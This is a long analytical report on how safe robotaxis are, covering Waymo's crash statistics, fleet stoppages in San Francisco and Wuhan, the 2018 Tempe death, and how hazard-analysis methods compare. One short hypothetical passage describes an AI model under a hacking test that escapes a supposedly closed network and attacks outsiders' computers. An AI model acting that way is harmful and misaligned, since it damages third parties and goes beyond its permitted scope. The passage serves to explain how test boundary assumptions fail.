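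They also adjust the human injury rate upward, because the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for the other two outcomes, which probably makes the human drivers look safer than they are.

The method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The June 2026 data show the same pattern, with 15 such injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes now make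 up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and they often depend on how the driver behind reacts.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has checked the comparison in a different way. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas human drivers often don't report real crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed duplicates, incidents on private land and cases in which a person was driving. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police.

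Of those crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo vehicles, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results for single cities agree less well. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes. Their human benchmark for San Francisco covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, and has about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark has 6.7. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of this fivefold difference, and the choice of streets probably explains most of the rest. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco is lower than either benchmark, but a percentage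 for one city is hard to interpret without knowing which human drivers it refers to.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than for the latest generation of human-driven cars. This comparison largely answers the common objection that the average human driver is too weak a benchmark because, as ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out, the average includes very old cars without modern safety technology. The newer-car benchmark still includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could.

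Robotaxis also travel empty for part of the day, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in crashes that set off airbags is about as large as the reduction in injuries. Differences between roads are harder to dismiss, because nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

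None of this can be applied to other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every operator that reports to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage data, but it cannot show whether an operator crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

### How far a fleet has to drive

Suppose that crashes happen independently, at an average of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is then e^(−λn). If a fleet has no crashes in n kilometres, statisticians can exclude, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is:

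λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To show that a vehicle has no more than one collision per 3.85 million kilometres, a developer would need about 11.6 million kilometres without a collision. A single collision would raise the requirement to about 18.3 million.

These distances once seemed impractical to drive, but they no longer do for common kinds of crash. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's fleet had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March, so it drove about 50 million miles in the following three months. At that pace, it covers 11.6 million kilometres in about two weeks.

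Showing a lower rate of fatal crashes takes much longer. In the human data that Teoh and colleagues used, about one vehicle was in a fatal crash for every 45 million miles of driving. Showing a lower rate than that would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or eight months of driving at Waymo's current pace. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles. With so few expected, even half that number could easily be due to chance. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately.

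Miles driven with an old software version are evidence about the new one only if the change did no harm. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data in each group, and that researchers pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a sensible way to measure how much good the fleet has done so far, but a poor way to detect a harmful recent update. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, two weeks of driving with it would lower the pooled reduction only from 82.1% to 81.6%. Waymo relies on a separate assessment before each release to catch such problems.

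### Harm without a collision

These figures count only crashes, so they omit the delay when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching it. They would also omit the traffic that Waymo's vehicles held up during the San Francisco power cut. If a patient dies of a heart attack because an ambulance came late, doctors will record the heart attack and not a traffic incident.

Waymo's crash comparison includes only crashes in which something touches a Waymo vehicle. It counts a crash in which another driver hits a stopped robotaxi. But if a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, Waymo leaves the crash out, even if it has reported the crash to NHTSA. The rule is reasonable because police records also leave out vehicles that nobody touched, so including them on only one side would distort the comparison. But it excludes some of the harm that badly placed vehicles can cause,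 and a fleet can have many of them at once.

### The same software in every vehicle

The calculation of 3/n assumes that each kilometre is a separate trial. Vehicles with the same software, maps and remote staff can fail for the same reason at the same time, so their kilometres are partly repetitions of one trial. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with the formula:

effective distance = distance / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

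Here m is the number of kilometres in a cluster, for example 1,000 vehicles each driving one kilometre at the same time, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, the divisor is 10.99, so 100 million kilometres provide about as much information as 9 million independent ones.

A correlation of 0.01 is a strong assumption for rare events. It means that when one vehicle in the cluster crashes, each of the others has roughly a 1% chance of crashing in the same kilometre, so about ten others would crash with it on average. Ordinary collisions are unlikely to cluster like that. Even if they did, the interval around Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would widen only to about 71% to 89%. The objection therefore only slightly weakens the claim that individual vehicles are safe.

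Correlation between vehicles weakens any claim about the fleet much more. In the hypothetical power cut, 950 of the 1,000 robotaxis stop for the same reason, so the correlation is close to 1 and 1,000 vehicles provide hardly more information than one. The natural unit of experience is then a year of operation in one city, however many vehicles are on the road. By mid-2026, Waymo had accumulated about 15 such years across Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, counting from the launch years in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). If no fleet-wide stoppage had happened in that time, the same calculation would rule out only rates above one per city every five years, but San Francisco did have one. The fleets were also much smaller for most of those 15 years than they are now, so even this limited record partly describes a different system.

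### Situations not yet met

Past driving also contains some information about what it has missed. Suppose that engineers log 400 unusual events and sort them into kinds, and that 60 of those kinds have occurred only once. An estimate named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good gives the probability that the next event will be of a new kind:

P(new kind) ≈ kinds seen once / events = 60/400 = 15%

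This is because 60 of the 400 events in the log are each the only one of their kind. If one event is removed at random, the chance that it would be new to someone who had seen only the other 399 is therefore 60 in 400.

The 15% depends on how finely the engineers sort events into kinds. If they count a dark traffic light in the rain separately from one in dry weather, more kinds will have occurred only once. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the new event will be, and it assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, which isn't true in a new city. Waymo says that the cities in its crash data have no appreciable snowfall, so its record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow. In July 2026, it was preparing to start driverless operation in Denver, where it snows regularly in winter.

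Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more pessimistic. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), he considers developers who drive their vehicles until something goes wrong, fix the problem and resume driving. This works if a few kinds of surprise cause most of the problems. It may fail if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of kinds, each extremely rare, together make up a substantial share of all surprises.

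As a hypothetical example, if surprises come from 100 equally likely kinds, a fleet that has had 400 surprises will have encountered about 98 of the kinds, and fixing those removes about 98% of the problem. If there are 100,000 equally likely kinds, fixing every kind encountered in 400 surprises removes only about 0.4% of it. Koopman's argument therefore depends on how heavy the tail is.

Waymo's crash rate is still low after 271.3 million miles, which limits how much rare situations can matter for a single vehicle. Such situations add to the crash rate in proportion to how often they happen and how badly the vehicle handles them. Waymo similarly argues that a system unable to cope with unusual situations could not have such a record. This seems right for surprises that affect one vehicle at a time, but the argument is weak for those that affect the whole fleet at once, because there have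 been few opportunities for them in 15 years of city operation.

Koopman's remedy is for a vehicle to recognise unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them. The vehicles in the hypothetical fleet do this by stopping and asking for help, which starts the backlog.

### Do the benefits outweigh rare fleet events?

Someone who accepts all of these gaps could still think the crashes avoided matter more. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state road safety offices, holds roughly this view. In its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA's chief executive complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which releasing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers prevented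 more harm than waiting for much better ones.

The numbers support this reply at today's scale. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, Waymo's fleet would avoid about 40 crashes a year involving death or serious injury. If each of its five cities had a fleet-wide stoppage once every five years, there would be an average of one stoppage a year. To cancel the benefit, each stoppage would have to kill or seriously injure at least 40 people, through delayed ambulances or in some other way, which seems unlikely.

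More traffic could also reduce the benefit, as Teoh and colleagues note. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but its own results imply a much higher threshold. At 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, robotaxis would have to drive about five and a half miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

But the number of crashes avoided grows in proportion to mileage, while the harm from a stoppage may jump once a fleet passes a certain size. The benefit might therefore outweigh the harm for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles but not for one of 100,000. The operator could also hire more remote assistants, which would reduce the risk of a stoppage while still avoiding the same crashes.

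Data that operators and cities could already collect would do much to settle the question. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised driving. IIHS president David Harkey says the current federal system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. To study fleet events, researchers would also need the time, place and length of every unplanned stop, so they could count how many vehicles were stopped at once. Matching those stops with ambulance dispatch and hospital records would show how long the delays were and how they affected patients. Researchers would need the same records from power cuts and network failures in which the fleet kept moving, because they can't calculate a rate from only the events in which it stopped.

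## Case reports of failures between systems

Fleet-wide stoppages are too rare to yield a reliable rate, but a detailed account of one can show how it happened. If a part failed to meet its own specification, better testing of that part might have been enough to prevent the stoppage. If a component analysis with a wider boundary would have found the hazard, the engineers set the scope too narrowly and could have corrected this with existing methods. Complexity is a better explanation when every part met its specification and only a simulation, or the event itself, could have exposed the hazard.

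### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and officials advised residents to stay at home. The most detailed timeline is in Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | Traffic lights start to go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
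| About 15:00 | Waymo starts to bring cars back to its depot because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for human confirmation rise far above the usual number, and replies slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service and hurries to park or recall the cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. A car at a dark light sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Waymo introduced this check early in its deployment and found that it worked in smaller outages, but this time the assistants could not keep up with the requests.

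The fleet coped with dark traffic lights for about five hours before the backlog formed. A queue behaves like this when demand gradually rises past what the staff can handle. But Waymo did not report how many lights were dark at each hour, so a spreading outage or the evening traffic could also explain the timing. Nobody can tell whether the backlog would have cleared by itself, because Waymo took the cars off the road. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie recalls calling Waymo's chief executive to demand this after hearing that robotaxis were blocking emergency vehicles.

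According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One of the fires was the substation fire, so the stopped cars could have prolonged the power cut that had stopped them, though no official has reported that they did.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency workers was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the line 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The city therefore had trouble reaching the company when it most needed cars moved.

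### Vehicles or stoppages?

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) and SFCTA both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure cannot be right, because Waymo told the CPUC that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and Axios put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000.

The figure evidently comes from the 1,593 "stoppage events" in Waymo's filing. The CPUC defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. The 829 vehicles therefore averaged just under two stoppages each.

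Even as a count of stoppages, 1,593 is hard to interpret. It includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers, and Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. The number may therefore exaggerate the effect of the confirmation requests. It may also understate the worst delays, because a two-minute stop and a two-hour stop each count once. Waymo has not said how many cars were stopped in the road at the same time, which is what matters to an ambulance driver.

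More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, people had to retrieve the car. Some of those cars were already parked out of the way. Waymo knows of two that emergency workers moved.

### Correct cars and late answers

Whether any part failed depends on what its specification required. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The assistants replied late, but Waymo says only that the delays were longer than typical, so it is unclear whether the assistants missed a target.

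SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot complete its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the concept needs a minimum requirement, and he thinks these traffic jams show why. If a car can wait in the middle of a junction and still satisfy the definition, the specification is too weak.

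An analyst who drew the system boundary wide enough to include the cars, the assistants and a district's traffic lights would probably have found the hazard just by asking what happens when all the lights fail. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power.

A simple simulation could also have shown the overload, given the number of assistants and how often a car requests help at a dark traffic light. Waymo could have estimated that frequency from the smaller outages. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that the company analyses demand for assistance in great detail and can increase the supply. If Waymo was already doing this analysis in December, the analysis either left out an outage of this size or underestimated its effect.

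Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. Reducing requests is probably cheaper than employing enough assistants for the worst day, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo added as a precaution. The company has to show that the cars are reliable enough without those checks.

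On 2 March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo about the blackout. The company apologised and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising urgent problems. It declined to say how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices built into Waymo's software, but the company's representative would not commit to that at the hearing.

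### The Presidio, 4 July 2026

Some of these changes dealt specifically with dark traffic lights, but the next large jam had a different trigger. After Fourth of July fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, crowds tried to leave the Presidio, a park at its southern end, while the bridge was closed. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded. Some ran out of power in the traffic and had to be towed. Waymo spoke of "several" vehicles and blamed extreme congestion.

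The reports contain no evidence of a broken part. A battery that runs flat after hours in a queue may still have met its specification. As an invented example, if a car has 10 kilowatt-hours left and its computers and air conditioning use 2.5 kilowatts while it stands still, its battery will run flat in four hours. If the car then blocks the lane, the cars behind it wait longer and drain their batteries further.

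Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, which may have made the jam worse. Koopman pointed out that a car that cannot communicate cannot get help, and that Waymo has too few remote assistants to free 100 stuck cars at once. However, he was describing how such a jam could develop, and Waymo has not confirmed that its cars lost contact.

*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Lurie and Uber both blamed the robotaxis for bringing traffic to a standstill. Uber competes with Waymo, so it is not a neutral critic. A large crowd and a closed bridge would have caused long delays anyway, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the robotaxis added. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl, which suggests that a crowd alone does not stop the fleet.

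The date and the crowd were predictable, so an analysis that included them could also have examined battery charge and phone coverage. The jam would have been harder to simulate than the December backlog, because one model would have to combine traffic, batteries and communications. The Presidio jam is poorly documented, but it is a good candidate for harmful emergent behaviour if several of these factors had to combine to cause it.

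### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about robotaxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Police recorded no injuries, but some other vehicles rear-ended stopped cars.

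Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. He could open the door but did not want to step into fast traffic. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause.

The official cause, based on the police's preliminary finding, is a "system failure", which explains very little. On 2 April, a city transport official promised to publish the results of an investigation. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July, said that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not explained the fault or how it had fixed it.

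Unofficial accounts mostly agree with each other. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than suffered a fault in their driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), states as fact, without giving a source, that the link to the cloud failed and triggered a rule requiring the cars to stop where they were.

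If that account is right, Wuhan was a common-cause failure, not an emergent one. One way to distinguish the two is to imagine a single car in the same conditions without the rest of the fleet. A lone car in Wuhan would still have stopped when it lost its link. A lone car at a dark traffic light in San Francisco would have received a prompt reply and driven on, because the delay came from all the other cars sending requests at once.

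The harm in Wuhan may still have involved some interaction. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) quotes a passenger who called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, which would make sense if passengers in 100 cars were calling the same few people. The central computers could also have failed from the kind of overload that software engineers call metastable, and outsiders cannot rule this out without Baidu's records.

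Treating the stoppage as a common-cause failure makes it easier to anticipate, though no less serious. A fault tree that included the central computers would show that every car depends on them. Engineers could then test the fallback by cutting the link to one car, without simulating the whole city. But they would also have to judge the result correctly. In the small safety case for the invented fleet, a car passes its test if it loses contact and stops without hitting anything, even if it stops on an elevated road.

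A remedy for one failure may not help with the other. More remote assistants would have shortened the queue in San Francisco but would have done little for cars in Wuhan that could not reach them. Those cars needed to be able to pull over on their own, as Zhu recommends.

### The death in Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a dual carriageway in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. Burton and colleagues summarise its report.

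The software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different moments, and restarted its prediction of her path each time the classification changed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was unavoidable, but Uber had designed it not to brake in that situation, to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The design relied on an attentive human operator to take over, and the operator was watching something on her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking so that it would not conflict with the system under test.

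The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to guard against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and a median that appeared to have footpaths.

Burton and colleagues argue that the software's limitations and the operator's behaviour can both be seen as emergent properties. They attribute these at least partly to decisions by managers and regulators who did not understand the risks or how much they needed to include in the system. Commercial pressure and the wish to encourage innovation made this worse.

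The simpler reading is that Uber made several bad design decisions and did not supervise its operators properly. An engineer could have found most of these faults by reading the design and asking what would happen if the operator looked away. The effect of suppressing braking, for example, is easy to calculate. Suppose a car travelling at 40 miles an hour recognises an unavoidable collision 1.2 seconds away. If it starts braking 0.3 seconds later, at 7 metres per second squared, it will hit at about 22 miles an hour instead of 40. These figures are illustrative, not a reconstruction of the accident.

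The simpler reading explains the death better. The crash does not meet the York definition of emergence, because someone who knew that the software would not brake and that nobody was checking on the operators could have predicted that the car would eventually hit something. It involved only one car and did not depend on crossing a threshold.

The software was safe only if the operator paid attention, and long periods of successful automated driving made attention harder to sustain. In contract terms, the software depended on an assumption about the operator that nobody guaranteed. The software and an alert operator could each have done well in separate tests. A simulation of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle might have exposed the repeated changes of classification, but if it also included an ideal operator, the simulated car would have stopped in time.

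The York reading is more useful for explaining why nobody corrected the faults, because it includes the company's release process and the state's oversight, which an analysis of the braking software would leave out. But managers can neglect known risks even when nothing hard to predict emerges. An analysis made after the event also does not show that the York framework would have prevented it.

### A test that is not closed

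A boundary assumption can also fail during testing. In a hypothetical case, a company tests whether an AI model can break into computer systems. Everyone believes the test network is closed, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet, and the model attacks a stranger's computers. This is a failure of one part, which checking the network connection would reveal. But the testers may never make that check if their safety case assumes the network is closed instead of requiring evidence. Repeating the test on the same network would add no evidence that it is closed.

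### How regulators responded

China responded to the Baidu outage in Wuhan by restricting the whole industry. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes a suspension of new licences for vehicles that need no human driver within their stated conditions. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. Three national agencies also told local governments to review their pilot schemes and strengthen monitoring. Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped, but its rivals' existing services continued.

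The suspension of permits has since ended. The national review finished in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again. In October, the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

Baidu's recovery in Wuhan has been slower. Residents saw its cars on the roads again in July, some with safety drivers, and by August people could order rides in parts of the outer districts. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported on 27 November, in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), that Baidu was testing cars in one district to prepare for restoring its commercial service in stages.

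China is also changing its rules. The July article on Phoenix describes a draft national standard, completed in June, that requires a vehicle to handle the loss of communications or remote assistance on its own. This directly addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan. A draft road traffic law, which legislators first considered in August, would hold manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated system is driving, unless they prove that something else was to blame. The standard is probably the more useful of the two against fleet stoppages, because a hundred separate violations would not necessarily reveal their shared cause.

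The suspension gave other operators time to look for the same fault in their own fleets, but the public record does not show what to look for. Regulators may have shared the findings privately.

California did not suspend Waymo's permits after the blackout. Its two regulators opened inquiries, and the Department of Motor Vehicles said it was writing standards for remote drivers, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Regulators can act more easily on one serious injury than on delays across a city, and they had been much stricter in 2023, when they revoked the permit of another company, Cruise, after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

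Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the agency's current rulemaking to address. It argued that its cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already identified improvements. This argument covers whether each car drove well, but not the concern of Koopman and Cummings, who want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman also thinks regulators should demand proof that a fleet can cope with an earthquake.

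A state law, AB 1777, did set a measurable requirement for one shared service. From July 2026, operators must let emergency workers reach a human on a dedicated phone line within 30 seconds. The 53-minute call in December would have exceeded that limit about a hundredfold. After the Presidio jam, Lurie asked the state for rules on major events and emergencies that would hold companies to a standard of "prove it before you deploy it". The United States still had no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles in May 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

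### Hindsight, selection and the missing denominator

The San Francisco case shows that cars can cross thousands of dark junctions correctly and still obstruct an ambulance as a fleet. One well-documented case is enough to refute the general claim that a fleet is safe if each car is, so a safety case that relies on this claim is invalid, however rare such events are.

It is harder to judge what engineers should have foreseen. In every case here, a wider boundary seems likely to have exposed the hazard, and that consistency is a reason to suspect hindsight. Once people know that a substation burned, they can easily draw a boundary that includes substations. A month earlier, an analyst would have had to pick that hazard from a list that also included floods, parades, phone failures and cyberattacks, then trace each one to its effect on the assistants' queue. Smith's earlier campaign for a stricter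 minimal risk condition is better evidence of foresight than any comment made afterwards.

Early explanations can also be wrong. Days after the blackout, experts told Axios that they suspected a loss of mobile phone service. In a filing six weeks later, Waymo blamed the number of requests. Someone who accepted the first explanation would have asked for better radio links, which would still have delivered the requests to overloaded staff. Waymo's explanation fits the known facts, but Waymo has the most at stake, and outsiders have not seen the records behind it.

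The cases are also a biased sample. Robotaxis that block a city centre on a Saturday before Christmas are more likely to be filmed than ten that stop on an industrial estate at night. Researchers who want to illustrate complexity will also choose accidents with many causes. Most published cases involve several interacting organisations, but this sample cannot show that most failures do.

The cases also don't show how often such failures occur. Waymo's confirmation checks worked in an unknown number of smaller outages, and its fleet has served other large events without a publicised breakdown. The 1,593 stoppages during the blackout have no public baseline, because nobody outside the company and its regulator knows how many occur on a normal Saturday. Waymo includes such data in its quarterly reports to the CPUC. It released the blackout figure voluntarily and maintains that the other figures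 are confidential.

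## Studies of methods for finding interaction hazards in advance

Researchers can avoid hindsight by giving analysts a description of a system, having them apply a method, and checking which hazards they find.

A small example shows how the main methods differ. A robotaxi from the invented fleet reaches a dark traffic light, sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the reply. Ten assistants serve 1,000 vehicles and take 30 seconds per request. The hazard is that waiting robotaxis block the road, as they did in San Francisco.

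### Starting from faulty parts

In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with a known hazard, such as "a robotaxi blocks a junction for ten minutes", and works down to its causes. The vehicle may have received no reply or failed to act on one. It may have received no reply because the main and backup radio links both failed, or because no assistant was free. The analyst continues until every branch ends in a basic event, then lists the smallest combinations of basic events that would cause the hazard.

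The tree can therefore include the shortage of assistants. But the analyst has to assign it a probability, and an estimate based on records from ordinary days would be close to zero. In a power cut, the true probability depends on how many other vehicles are waiting, which a tree for one vehicle leaves out.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from parts to hazards. The analyst lists how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) rate each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to rank the failures. A late reply from an assistant might get 3 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection. Its score of 6 out of a possible 125 would put it near the bottom of the list.

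Sulaman and colleagues warn that these scores can mislead. In their analysis of a car that brakes automatically, they give an attacker impersonating a measuring device the highest severity rating but a score of only 15, because they consider the attack very unlikely. They also note that FMEA covers only one cause at a time. It would therefore list a waiting robotaxi in a single row that looks harmless, even if hundreds were waiting at once.

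### Starting from control and feedback

Leveson's method, STPA, treats the system as a set of control loops. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives, then considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. For the assistant's confirmation, the results might be as follows.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
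| Missing | No confirmation comes, and the vehicle stays in the junction |
| Given when it is unsafe | The assistant confirms although a tram is approaching |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The confirmation arrives after the traffic has changed |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Permission to cross stays in force after the lights come back on |

Next, the analyst looks for how each of these could happen, including when nothing has failed. Thomas's *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* presents STPA as a way to find causes that fault trees overlook, such as flawed requirements. In the robotaxi example, an assistant may see video from one vehicle but not the length of the queue, and the manager who could recall vehicles may not see the queue either.

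An analyst using STPA can readily find the late reply and the missing feedback, but whether they find the backlog depends on the diagram. If it shows one vehicle and one assistant, a late reply looks like a problem with that assistant. If it shows 1,000 vehicles sharing ten assistants, the analyst is much more likely to ask what happens when all the vehicles send requests at once.

The same scheme can describe AI agents. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum post about loss of control over AI, says a good controller can observe its surroundings, act on them, interpret what it observes and decide what to do. An analyst could look for weaknesses in each of these abilities, whether the controller is a person or a program.

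### Normal variation that adds up

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) for cases in which people and machines work roughly as usual and the result is still bad. The analyst divides the work into functions, such as "cross the junction" and "answer a request", and records each function's input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, and how much its output normally varies. The analyst then traces how variation in one function affects the others.

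Suppose the invented fleet sends 1,000 requests an hour and the average wait is nine seconds. If vehicles become slightly more cautious and send 10% more requests, the wait rises to about 26 seconds. If assistants take 10% longer over each request, it rises to about 28 seconds. Neither change would worry anyone on its own, but if both happen at once, staff receive 1,100 requests an hour and can answer only about 1,090, so the queue grows for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate.

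FRAM leads the analyst to examine this combination, but the calculation comes from queueing theory. A diagram of the functions would show that requests feed into the assistants' work, but not that 10% is too much.

### What comparisons have found

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. The students formed three groups of seven and analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once, on a different system, after two hours of training in it. They had two hours per session to write software safety requirements.

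Recall was the number of requirements found with one method divided by the total found with all three. Coverage was the same ratio for types of requirement, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs.

| Method | Average recall | Average coverage | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 |
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 |

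The differences in recall were statistically significant. STPA took about a quarter longer than FMEA but produced about a third more requirements, so it produced slightly more per minute. The STPA groups came close to the two-hour limit and might have found more with extra time.

These results are weaker than they look, because each average is based on only three group sessions and the students rated their own experience of safety analysis as low. The recall figures also add up to 1, which can happen only if no requirement appeared on two lists or if the total counted shared requirements more than once. Either way, recall here measures how long each list was compared with the others, not how many of the system's real hazards the students found.

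Sulaman and colleagues used experienced analysts, but only one for each method. Both analysts studied a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The researchers took the system's description from patents and published literature. One researcher first analysed the system with STPA, and another later applied FMEA without reviewing the STPA results. They estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

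The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21. According to the paper's text, the lists shared 13 hazards, but its matching table matches 13 FMEA entries to only 11 STPA hazards, because the FMEA analyst sometimes split one hazard into two. By the table's count, there were 30 different hazards: 11 found by both analysts, 11 only by the STPA analyst and 8 only by the FMEA analyst. Each analyst therefore missed at least a quarter of them.

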